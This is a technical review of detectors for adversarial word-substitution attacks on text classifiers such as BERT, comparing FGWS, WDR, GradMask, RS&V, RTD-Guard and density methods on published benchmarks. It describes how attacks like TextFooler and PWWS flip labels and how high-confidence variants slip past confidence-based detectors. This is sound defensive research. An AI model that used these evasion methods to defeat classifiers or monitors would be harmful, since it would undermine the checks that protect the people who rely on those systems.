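Item B is more suspicious by maximum probability and entropy, but item A is more suspicious by margin. An attack that only just flips the label should resemble A, so in theory margin is the best score for detecting such attacks. In practice, the scores may differ little. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a score equivalent to entropy gave results very similar to those of maximum probability.

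That paper established maximum probability as a standard baseline, but it covered ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike the training data, leaving adversarial inputs to separate work. In one test, a simple classifier of film reviews mislabelled 11.9% of them. A correctly labelled review had higher confidence than a mislabelled one 82% of the time, but the average confidence on mislabelled reviews was still 74%. Confidence was therefore useful for ranking predictions but a poor estimate of the chance of being right. An image classifier trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still considers the baseline hard to beat.

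### Why attacks often leave confidence low

Most attack programs stop searching as soon as the label flips. The correct label is still ahead just before the last edit, so the wrong label's lead can be no larger than the effect of that edit. In three attacked news items that Zhu and colleagues print, the model's confidence in the original labels was between 97% and 99% before the attack, and its confidence in the wrong labels afterwards was 54%, 63% and 72%.

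Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, call low confidence a shortcut that detectors rely on. The attacks caught by RDE, the density detector, had small margins on average, and RDE classified many attacks with large margins as clean. RDE doesn't use the output probabilities, so a detector can depend on low confidence without measuring it.

A single edit can also move a text well past the boundary, as "spotless" did. This is probably more common in short texts, where each word has more influence, but it also happens in long ones. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a long review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash". After the attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", the classifier labelled the review positive with about 98% confidence.

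An attacker can also keep searching until the model is confident in the wrong label. Yin and colleagues changed the goal function to require that the wrong label reach a minimum probability $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ at 0.9 for reviews and news, to match the model's average confidence on ordinary texts. With this requirement, a detector based on maximum probability caught 31.2% of TextFooler attacks on short film reviews, down from 64.0%, at a 10% false-alarm rate.

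A result from Rusert gives a rough idea of how often standard attacks leave the classifier highly confident. To protect detectors from texts written to trigger false alarms, he kept a flag only if the classifier's confidence was below a cut-off. On news items, a cut-off of about 0.9 reduced the share of PWWS attacks caught by FGWS, the word-frequency detector, from 96.8% to 88.9%. Roughly 8% of the attacks must therefore have left the classifier more than about 90% confident.

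*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) reports an average maximum probability of 49.6% on attacked film reviews. A model choosing between two classes always gives one of them a probability of at least 50%, so this figure must measure something else.

Measuring confidence only once can also cause false alarms. A genuine review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot may leave the classifier as uncertain as an attack would.

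### What calibration changes

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the texts that it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

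where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had got worse even as networks made fewer errors. The remedy it favoured is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and a $T$ above 1 corrects this by shrinking the gaps between logits. The developer picks the $T$ that best fits a set of held-out labelled examples. Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, because the largest logit remains the largest.

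Temperature scaling changes very little for a two-class detector that uses a single confidence reading. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 55% becomes 53%. The texts stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change, and neither does the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate once the threshold is adjusted.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose the model gives one news item 75% confidence and splits the rest evenly among three other topics. It gives a second item 62% and puts nearly all the rest on one other topic. With $T = 2$, these confidences fall to about 50% and 55%, so the first item becomes the more suspicious one.

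Calibration does not make confidence trustworthy under attack. It means that confidence matches accuracy on average over ordinary texts. A successful attack always produces a wrong label, so accuracy on successfully attacked texts is zero at every level of confidence. A model could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary reviews and still be 98% confident about the "tough trash" review.

### Changing the text and looking again

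Methods based on confidence shift take the label $c$ that the victim model predicts for the incoming text $x$, edit the text to get $x'$, and compare $p(c \mid x)$ with $p(c \mid x')$. If the attacker's words produced the label, removing them should change it, whereas the label of a clean text should usually stay the same because the remaining words still support it.

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, took 1,000 news items that a small neural network had classified correctly, along with TextFooler's attacked versions of them, and replaced a random 40% of the words with a symbol for an unknown word. The network still classified over 90% of the clean items correctly, and it recovered the right label for about half of the attacked ones.

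The edits could have this effect without changing the attacker's words. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an attack program picks each substitute in the context of the others, so the combination fails when some of the surrounding words change. Random edits still missed half of the attacks, and most other methods try to choose which words to edit more carefully.

### Replacing rare words: FGWS

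Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), a method from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, relies on attackers' tendency to use rare words. In long film reviews attacked by PWWS, the typical substitute was about 12 times rarer in the training data than the word it replaced. The difference was even larger, about 67 times, when the researchers swapped in synonyms at random. Rarity therefore seems to come from the use of synonym lists and not from the search for a damaging word. A detector that looked only at word frequency would also flag harmless rewording, so FGWS checks whether the rare words matter to the prediction:

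1. Find every word whose frequency in the victim model's training data is below a cut-off $\delta$.
2. For each one, collect its synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors. Substitute the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the original.
3. Run the victim model on both versions, and flag the text if $p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

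In the paper's example, the model labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the model labels the result negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happens to restore both original words, so the label returns to positive at 99.9% and the probability of the negative label falls by about 56 percentage points.

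FGWS runs the victim model only twice, but it needs word counts from the training data, which a firm that rents its classifier may not have. Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ using clean texts, so that at most 10% of them raised a false alarm, but they chose $\delta$ using a simple baseline attack from earlier research.

An attacker could respond by using only common words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that attacks became much weaker when each substitute had to be as frequent as the original word. But Moon and colleagues report that attacks restricted to common words can still succeed.

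### Testing every word: WDR

Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), from Mosca and colleagues, tests each word in turn. It does not literally delete the word but replaces it with an unknown-word symbol. It then records how far the predicted label is still ahead of its closest rival:

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = z_c(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x \setminus x_i),$$

where $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without word $x_i$, and $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. A negative value means that removing this one word changes the label. The table shows the logit gaps for the "worst trash" review before and after the attack.

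| Word removed | Gap in the original review | Gap in the attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The model still firmly classifies the original review as negative when "worst" is removed. It was about 98% confident that the attacked review was positive, but removing either "tough" or "silly" changes its prediction back to negative. A detector that checked the model's confidence only once would probably have missed the attack.

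WDR sorts the gaps and gives them to a small ensemble of decision trees trained to tell attacked texts from clean ones. In the main experiment, Mosca and colleagues trained the ensemble on 3,000 film reviews, half of them attacked. The first three gaps in the sorted list influenced its decisions most. The researchers suggest this is because changing two or three words is usually enough for an attack.

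WDR can use a commercial interface that returns precise probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A bigger drawback is that it needs one query per word. It also has trouble with short reviews, because the model's prediction for an unaltered ten-word review may depend on a single adjective, just as it does for an attacked one.

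### Following the gradient: GradMask

GradMask, from Moon and colleagues, avoids testing every word by using the victim model's gradients to pick the candidates. Like the best version of GPS, the embedding-drift detector, it scores each token by the gradient of the loss for the predicted label with respect to the token's input vector $v_t$:

$$\text{importance of token } t = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{v_t} \bigl(-\log p(c \mid x)\bigr) \bigr\rVert.$$

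GradMask replaces the tokens with the highest scores with a mask symbol, runs the model again, and squares the change in the probability of $c$. This takes two runs and one gradient calculation, so the defender needs full access to the model. GradMask is not trained on adversarial examples, but the reported tests mask one, two or three tokens depending on the attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not choose the number that way.

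Ranking tokens by gradient identifies many of the words an attacker changed, but not all. With RoBERTa as the victim model, the five highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the edited tokens in film reviews and 49% in news items. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the shares were 48% and 32%.

Moon and colleagues also report that squaring the confidence change raised AUROC on film reviews from 0.712 to 0.955. If the score is the size of the change, squaring can't have caused this improvement, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and squaring positive numbers preserves their order. The two versions probably differed in some other way, such as how they handled cases where masking raised the confidence.

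### Random synonyms and a vote: RS&V

Wang and colleagues built Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V) on their random-editing experiment. It replaces words with synonyms instead of unknown-word symbols because synonyms damage clean texts less. RS&V makes 25 versions of the incoming text, each time replacing a random 60% of the words in a news item, or 80% in a long film review, and leaving very common words alone. It adds up the logits from the 25 versions and takes the class with the highest total. If this class differs from the prediction for the unedited text, RS&V flags the text and returns the new class as the corrected label.

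The method takes 26 runs of the victim model and no training. Like WDR, it needs only the model's precise output probabilities. It draws synonyms from the same sources as PWWS and TextFooler, so it may sometimes restore the original word by chance.

RS&V gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold for the operator to adjust. The operator could add one based on the winning class's lead in the vote, but the published version does not include this.

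### Looking for words that don't fit: RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard looks for words that seem out of place, whether or not they matter to the prediction. It uses ELECTRA, a pretrained language model whose training is similar to this task. One network replaces some tokens in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which tokens are replacements. Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training:

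1. The discriminator estimates, for each token in the text, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens, which gives the text $x^m$.
3. It runs the victim model on both versions and computes the squared confidence shift, $S(x) = \bigl(p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x^m)\bigr)^2$.
4. It flags the text if $S(x) > 0.09$, which means that the probability has moved by more than 0.3.

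One of the paper's examples is a news item about an Olympic cyclist, which the victim model labels as sport with 0.99 confidence. The attack's changes include replacing "medal" with "decorating" and "Wednesday" with "Domingos". The model labels the attacked version as science and technology with 0.63 confidence. After masking, it labels the item as sport with 0.98 confidence. The four class probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of science and technology is now at most 0.02. The shift is therefore at least $0.63 - 0.02 = 0.61$, and its square is at least 0.37, about four times the threshold.

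RTD-Guard evidently doesn't have to locate the changed words perfectly to restore the correct label. In one example, its masks covered only five of about eleven changed words, leaving "decorating" and "won" (for "winning") in the text, but the correct label still returned. In another, it masked an unedited word, "chief", along with parts of the attacker's phrase "hoax battalion leiter", and the correct label returned again.

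The fixed threshold affects confident and uncertain predictions differently. A text that starts at 99% confidence is flagged if its confidence falls below 69%, even though the label has not changed. One that starts at 55% has to fall below 25%, so in a two-class task the opposite label must rise above 75%.

The right threshold also depends on calibration. Suppose masking reduces the gap between two logits from 3 to 0.5. Confidence falls from 95% to 62%, and the squared shift is 0.11, which is enough to flag the text. If the developer had first calibrated the model with $T = 2$, confidence would have fallen from 82% to 56%. The squared shift would have been only 0.07, and the text would have passed. A team that recalibrates its model should therefore reset the threshold.

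The next table compares the five methods. Zhu and colleagues measured the times on 2,444 news items, which the victim model alone classified in 8.9 seconds.

| Method | Words it changes | Runs of the victim model | What else it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Rare ones | 2 | Training-data word counts, synonym lists, attacks for tuning | 78.3 s |
| WDR | Each in turn | One per word, plus one | Adversarial examples for training | 384.1 s |
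| GradMask | Those with the largest gradients | 2, plus a gradient | Full access to the model | 168.3 s |
| RS&V | Random ones | 26 | Synonym lists, training-data word counts | Not measured |
| RTD-Guard | Those that don't fit the context | 2 | A discriminator for the language | 35.3 s |

RTD-Guard was the fastest of the methods timed, though it took four times as long as classification alone. Its discriminator has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as a standard BERT.

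### Does it matter what replaces a suspicious word?

A mask symbol or a badly chosen synonym makes a sentence unnatural. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) argues that methods such as WDR, GradMask and RS&V therefore do not always return the text to the region where normal texts lie, which makes the change they measure less useful. Its detector, MLMD, uses a language model to fill each masked position with a word that fits the context.

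Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on the words RTD-Guard had selected. On news items attacked by TextFooler, AUROC was 0.984 with mask symbols, 0.980 with either a language model's suggestions or unknown-word symbols, and 0.976 with deletion. The choice of replacement seems to matter little for a detector that already picks the right words. It could matter more for a method that edits many words without knowing which are suspicious.

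### Do gradients mislead a defender?

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for not using gradients to choose which words to mask. The attacker ranks words by their importance to the correct label, but the defender sees only the label the attack produced. They say this mismatch severely weakens any defence that copies the attacker's ranking. They also argue that gradients cannot distinguish an attacker's word from one that carries the meaning of a clean text. In a clean review, the most important words are ones like "wonderful" or "dull", and masking several of them removes the evidence for the correct label and causes a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA rates least natural in clean text are more often names, rare terms and connectives, which a classifier usually does not need.

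The argument about the flipped label is weak for two-class tasks. If $g$ is the gap between the two logits and $p$ is the confidence in the predicted label, the gradients of the loss for the predicted label and for the other label are

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla_{v_t}\, g \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\,\nabla_{v_t}\, g.$$

The factors $1-p$ and $p$ are the same for every token, so the tokens rank in the same order for both labels. With more than two classes, the orders can differ, but they should be similar when the wrong and correct labels share nearly all the probability, as they often do just after a flip. The ranking may still differ between the original and attacked texts because the words have changed.

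The flipped label may even help a defender who tests words by removing them, because the defender wants to find the words that support the wrong label. In the "tough trash" review, removing the attacker's two words reduced the wrong label's lead the most. Zhu and colleagues later say that the words with high gradients in attacked texts are the ones that trigger the error.

Their argument about clean text has better support. As they masked more tokens, GradMask's F1 score fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. A test by Moon and colleagues, on only 100 pairs of texts, also supports the argument. They masked each word of a text in turn and kept only the largest change in confidence. On film reviews this had an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.961 for GradMask, because most clean texts also contained a word whose removal changed the prediction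 sharply. WDR makes nearly the same queries and works much better, so the weakness may come from keeping only the largest change.

With few masks, however, the problem hardly appears. Moon and colleagues measured the average squared shift in film reviews with RoBERTa as the victim model:

| Tokens masked | Attacked reviews | Clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.038 |
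| 3 | 0.598 | 0.043 |

The difference between attacked and clean reviews grew with each additional mask, so with up to three masks, the rest of the review must usually have preserved the correct label. The detector in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, to skip unimportant words in MLMD's word-by-word procedure. This avoided much of the computation without reducing detection. A clean word with a high gradient only adds some computation to this detector, whereas GradMask bases its whole decision on the words it masks. Gradients therefore seem good for narrowing the search but risky as the only guide when a detector masks many words at once.

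### Is confidence shift only a measure of distance to the boundary?

Confidence shift depends on how far the text is from the decision boundary and on how strongly the model responds to the edit. With two classes, let $g$ be the logit gap in favour of the predicted label and $\Delta$ the amount by which the edit reduces it. The shift is

$$\sigma(g) - \sigma(g - \Delta), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

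The table shows the effect of the same reduction, $\Delta = 3$, at three starting points.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Shift | Squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 31% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 83% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

At 99% confidence, the same change in the logits produces a much smaller shift, well below RTD-Guard's threshold. Some of the stability that researchers see in clean texts may therefore come from the softmax, because the model is usually very confident about them. The shift is greatest when the edit carries the text across the decision boundary to a point equally far on the other side. This is why it is larger at 90% confidence than at 55%, even though a text at 55% is closer to the boundary.

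RS&V depends most directly on the decision boundary, since it flags a text only if substituting random synonyms changes the model's label. It could also flag an ambiguous review that nobody has attacked, because that review may also lie near the boundary.

The WDR example suggests that attacked texts can be more sensitive to edits as well as closer to the boundary. Removing "worst" from the original review reduced the logit gap by 3.46, while removing "tough" from the attacked version reduced it by 7.66. Removing "absolutely", which the attacker had left alone, changed the gap by 0.03 in the original and 3.23 in the attacked version. These are changes in logits, so the softmax cannot have produced them. However, this is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration, and the original review was also farther from the boundary.

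Yin and colleagues provide broader evidence. One part of their detector, ADDMU, masks random words in 100 copies of a text and averages the probability that the model no longer gives to its original label:

$$\mathrm{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_i)\bigr).$$

The other part measures how much the prediction varies when the model randomly switches off some of its internal units. When TextFooler had to raise the model's confidence to 90% on short film reviews, ADDMU's detection rate fell only from 67.1% to 62.0%, while the rate for maximum probability halved. Predictions for some attacked texts therefore remain unstable even when the model is as confident about them as about ordinary texts.

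Researchers could separate the two influences more directly by comparing attacked and clean texts that start with the same confidence, and reporting the change in logits alongside the change in confidence. WDR's queries already provide the logits. If they changed equally in both groups, confidence shift would mostly be a computationally heavy way to measure distance to the boundary.

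## Which detects more attacks, geometry or confidence?

In the most recent comparison, the best confidence-shift detector caught more attacks than the best density detector, by about six percentage points on average. Using the density detector's originally published scores cuts that lead by about half. The comparison also omits the victim model's plain confidence, which did about as well as density in a test that included both.

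### Seven detectors on one benchmark

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on attacked texts from the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, who generated them with TextAttack. The victim model was BERT. Each detector has twelve scores, one for each combination of three datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp) and four word-level attacks (TextFooler, its tightened version, PWWS and BAE). The table gives two individual results and the averages over all twelve. Detection rates are percentages at a 10% false-alarm rate.

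| Detector | Signal | AUROC, BAE on AG News | Detection rate, PWWS on Yelp | Average AUROC | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | Fluency | 0.663 | 37.6 | 0.722 | 35.4 |
| Plain Gaussian | Geometry | 0.912 | 41.2 | 0.839 | 64.3 |
| FGWS | Confidence shift | 0.716 | 88.9 | 0.815 | 77.1 |
| RDE | Geometry | 0.953 | 83.8 | 0.958 | 92.2 |
| GradMask | Confidence shift | 0.945 | 94.8 | 0.961 | 95.1 |
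| WDR | Confidence shift | 0.958 | 94.5 | 0.965 | 95.8 |
| RTD-Guard | Confidence shift | 0.978 | 97.6 | 0.981 | 98.4 |

RTD-Guard had or tied for the highest detection rate in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was the tightened TextFooler on IMDB, where RDE detected 98.7% of attacks, WDR 98.2% and RTD-Guard 96.3%.

Detectors differ more within each family than between the two families. RDE caught 28 points more than the plain Gaussian, and RTD-Guard caught 21 points more than FGWS, but RDE and RTD-Guard differ by only six points. FGWS caught about 90% of PWWS attacks, which often introduce rare words, but only 62% to 65% of BAE attacks. A detector that measures confidence shift can therefore do worse than a good density detector if it changes the wrong words.

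AUROC understates the gap between the leading detectors. RDE and RTD-Guard differ by only 0.023 in AUROC on average, but at a 10% false-alarm rate RDE missed 7.8% of attacks and RTD-Guard missed about 1.7%.

### How firm is RTD-Guard's lead?

The twelve FGWS figures in this comparison are all within 0.7 points of those Yoo and colleagues published, so the test data must have been nearly the same. But five of the RDE figures are six to nine points lower than in the original paper. The figure for PWWS on Yelp, for example, is 83.8% instead of 92.7%. With the original figures, RDE's average detection rate would rise from 92.2% to 95.3%, level with GradMask and WDR but still three points behind RTD-Guard.

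Most of this remaining lead comes from PWWS, where RDE's original figures average 89.7% and RTD-Guard's average 97.9%. On the other three attacks, the averages are 97.2% and 98.5%. PWWS often substitutes synonyms that don't fit their context, and RTD-Guard is designed to detect such words, so its advantage on PWWS may come more from that than from its use of confidence.

RTD-Guard's detection rate drops when its language model is much smaller, which supports this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the 335-million-parameter discriminator with one of 14 million, the average detection rate fell to 95.7%, about the same as WDR's. With a 110-million-parameter discriminator, it was 98.1%. RDE doesn't use an outside language model.

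Yin and colleagues also tested RDE with BERT, using their own attacked texts. The table compares RDE's percentage detection rates in the three studies.

| Dataset and attack | Yoo and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| AG News, BAE | 96.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 97.9 | 72.0 | 95.8 |
| Yelp, BAE | 97.1 | 65.2 | 90.4 |
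| SST-2, TextFooler | 66.1 | 62.9 | – |
| SST-2, BAE | 48.0 | 44.2 | – |

On Yelp, results differ between studies by up to 32 points, far more than the gap between geometry and confidence in any one study. Perplexity, which doesn't use the victim model, caught 40.2% of TextFooler's attacks on Yelp in the first study and 45.7% in the second, so the attacked texts were probably similar. The difference may come from how the researchers trained BERT. Density scores can depend heavily on the victim model. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp, the plain Gaussian caught 41.3% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT and 95.0% of those on RoBERTa.

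The table also shows that Zhu and colleagues did not test on SST-2, a set of short film reviews that is the hardest of the benchmark's four datasets. RTD-Guard masks five tokens, a large part of a 16-word review, so its results on longer texts may not carry over to SST-2.

Two details in Zhu and colleagues' results may be errors. The plain Gaussian has identical scores for PWWS and BAE on Yelp on all three measures. Zhu and colleagues also report that BERT's accuracy on IMDB is 99.0%, although Yoo and colleagues measured 91.9%. Higher accuracy on clean text would make detection easier, because clean texts that the victim model misclassifies often look like attacks.

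### How layer, dataset and clean texts change the result

The 2023 STAKEOUT benchmark by Colombo and colleagues compares geometric detectors with perplexity but includes no confidence-shift detector. Across its nine attacks on BERT, halfspace-mass depth had an average AUROC of 0.920 on the last-layer embedding. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.888 on the same embedding and 0.901 on the logits, and perplexity averaged 0.761.

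However, depth has no clear lead. At a 90% detection rate, depth and Mahalanobis distance on the logits both had false-alarm rates of about 32%, each with a standard deviation of about 24 points across attacks, datasets and random draws.

The best choice also depended on the dataset. The table gives false-alarm rates at 90% detection, in per cent, averaged over BERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, embedding | Mahalanobis, logits | Depth, embedding | Depth, logits |
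|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41.5 | 37.2 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 46.1 |
| IMDB | 63.8 | 30.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| SST-2 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 |

Depth was best on both sets of film reviews, but on AG News the best score by a wide margin was Mahalanobis distance on the logits, the geometric score closest to confidence. On SST-2, computing Mahalanobis distance on the logits instead of an earlier layer cut false alarms by 19 points, though AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.816. Someone who wants to catch 90% of attacks would therefore choose the wrong layer if they looked only at AUROC.

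Results also depend on the attack. With BERT as the victim model, depth's false-alarm rate ranged from 7.9% for the tightened TextFooler to 68.9% for an attack that imitates common typos. Changing only the clean texts moved some results on IMDB by more than 30 points.

Colombo and colleagues describe their Mahalanobis detector as the one from Yoo and colleagues, but their formula uses the ordinary mean and covariance, without the kernel PCA and outlier removal that make up RDE. Their results therefore show that depth on average beats a Gaussian fitted without those two steps, but leave open whether it beats RDE.

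### Plain confidence, the missing baseline

Neither comparison includes maximum probability, the simplest confidence detector, so neither shows whether a detector catches more attacks than checking the model's confidence once would.

Yin and colleagues did include maximum probability, testing it on BERT with four datasets: SST-2, AG News, Yelp and SNLI, in which the model judges how two sentences relate. Of their four attacks, two swap words (TextFooler and BAE), one makes typos, and one (TextBugger) mainly alters characters. They then ran the high-confidence version of each attack. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with detection rates in per cent at a 10% false-alarm rate. DIST is a nearest-neighbour detector that compares a text's average distances to its 600 nearest training texts in different classes.

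| Detector | AUROC, standard attacks | Detection rate, standard attacks | Detection rate, high-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.771 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| DIST | 0.856 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| RDE | 0.870 | 63.6 | 45.2 |
| Maximum probability | 0.871 | 66.4 | 46.8 |
| ADDMU | 0.907 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

Maximum probability and RDE were almost equal on standard attacks. RDE detected slightly more of each of the four attacks on AG News, by at most 1.7 points, while maximum probability detected more of each on Yelp, by 1.9 to 12.8 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that detectors such as RDE and DIST, which compare an embedding with whole classes, may only be approximating the softmax probabilities.

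The high-confidence attacks support that suggestion, since they lowered the detection rates of RDE and maximum probability by about the same amount. The rate fell much less for ADDMU, which measures how unstable a prediction is when the input or the model changes at random. However, ADDMU's lead over RDE may partly reflect tuning, because Yin and colleagues tuned ADDMU using attacks on validation texts, whereas RDE uses none.

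Yin and colleagues are too harsh in describing existing detectors as worse than random guessing on high-confidence attacks because some of the detectors' F1 scores fell below 50%. A detector that flagged texts at random with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 10% of attacks and, in a balanced test, have an F1 score of about 17%. RDE's F1 score on high-confidence TextFooler attacks on SST-2 was 45.0%, and its AUROC was 0.815.

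Plain confidence is harder to compare with confidence shift because Zhu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used different test sets. The safest comparison is TextFooler on AG News, where RDE's detection rate was almost the same in both studies. Maximum probability detected 95.2% of those attacks, GradMask 95.4%, WDR 96.5% and RTD-Guard 97.5%. Masking words and running the model again therefore improved detection by at most 2.3 percentage points. The gain may be larger on short reviews, where maximum probability detected only 45% to 72% of attacks, but there are no RTD-Guard results for them.

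In some of the missed attacks on short reviews, the victim model was right to change its label because the attack had changed the review's sentiment. One attack, for example, changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to label attacked reviews as positive or negative. For BAE attacks on SST-2, the workers judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of those ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. A detector is marked down for passing texts whose sentiment has changed, even though passing them is sensible.

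### Two stronger geometric detectors

Other geometric methods may do better than RDE. Raina and Gales (2022) found in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that detectors designed for images, including Mahalanobis distance, did not transfer well to text. They proposed a detector that also uses the embedding but learns from attacked texts which directions to use.

They assume that a well-trained model stores the information it needs in a few directions of the embedding space, the ones along which the training texts vary most. An attack has to move the embedding along these directions to change the label. Because an attacked text is unlike the training texts, it should also leave traces, which they call residue, in directions the model does not use. They expect most of the residue in directions of medium variance, since the model removes almost all variation from the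 lowest-variance directions. A linear classifier trained on original and attacked texts should then be able to separate the two groups.

Raina and Gales tested the residue detector on film reviews, tweets, news items, encyclopedia entries and transcripts from a spoken English test. It beat both the image detectors and FGWS on many of these tasks. This result supports geometry over confidence shift, but FGWS is the weakest confidence-shift detector in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The residue detector also had the advantage of being trained on attacks, like WDR.

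CASN, the denoising detector, has even higher published scores. In the main tests by Bao and colleagues, its AUROC averages 0.983 over three datasets and four attacks, compared with 0.850 for RDE on the same texts. RTD-Guard averages a similar 0.981, but on different test data. CASN's near-perfect scores may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the texts, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that its many denoising steps make it very slow.

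### Running cost and access

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 news items. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, the plain Gaussian 40.6, RDE 63.9, perplexity 123.1 and WDR 384.1. Almost all of WDR's time went on querying the victim model. An item of the median length, 44 words, requires 45 queries, and at 8.9 seconds for each pass over the items, 45 passes would take about 400 seconds.

The times for the two density detectors, RDE and the plain Gaussian, probably include setup that a company would do only once. At the victim model's speed, computing embeddings for the 8,000 training texts that RDE uses would take about 29 seconds. Adding about 25 seconds for RDE's fitting and 8.9 seconds for classification gives 63 seconds, almost exactly the time measured for RDE. Without RDE's fitting, the total is 38 seconds, close to the plain Gaussian's 40.6.

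If that is right, a density detector such as RDE needs less computation than RTD-Guard in continuous use. The victim model already computes the embedding when it classifies a text, so RDE only compares that embedding with stored ones. RTD-Guard runs its discriminator and then runs the victim model a second time. Maximum probability needs no extra computation, while ADDMU needs far more, with 110 additional runs per text in most of Yin and colleagues' tests.

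The choice of detector often depends on access before accuracy, since a company that receives only output probabilities cannot use a density detector. For a company that runs its own classifier, RDE's low compute requirements may matter more than a few points of detection, particularly on long texts. Zhu and colleagues warn that RTD-Guard may fail on multilingual input.

### When attacks are rare

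Even the best of these detectors would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If a share $\pi$ of incoming texts are attacks, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flagged texts that are really attacks is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On average, RTD-Guard catches roughly 98% of attacks with 10% false alarms. If 1% of texts are attacks, about 9% of the texts it flags are real attacks. With RDE's 92% detection rate, the share is 8.5%. This difference in detection rate hardly affects a moderator who reviews the flagged texts.

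The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. If the detector caught 98% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean texts, about half of its flags would be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.11%, or one clean text in 900. In STAKEOUT, depth produced 32% false alarms at 90% detection. At those rates, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct.

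These studies do not report detection rates at such low false-alarm rates. The order of the detectors could change there, because AUROC and the detection rate at 10% false alarms depend little on the few clean texts that look most suspicious. The benchmark is also too small to measure performance precisely at these rates. Yoo and colleagues use at most 2,000 attacked texts per test and about as many clean ones, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean flagging about two clean texts.

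### Limits of the tests

BERT and RoBERTa, the victim models in most of these studies, date from 2018 and 2019. Newer classifiers may arrange their embeddings differently or have better-calibrated confidence, and either could change the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks that change whole words. Geometry and plain confidence both score lower against attacks that misspell words. In Yoo and colleagues' tests against BERT on IMDB, RDE's AUROC was 0.977 for TextFooler and 0.910 for an attack that makes typos. In Yin and colleagues' tests against the same kind of typo attack, the average detection rate was 54% for maximum probability and 52% for RDE. Tuck and Verma, whose GPS detector appears in none of these comparisons, also conclude that how well detection works depends on the type of attack.

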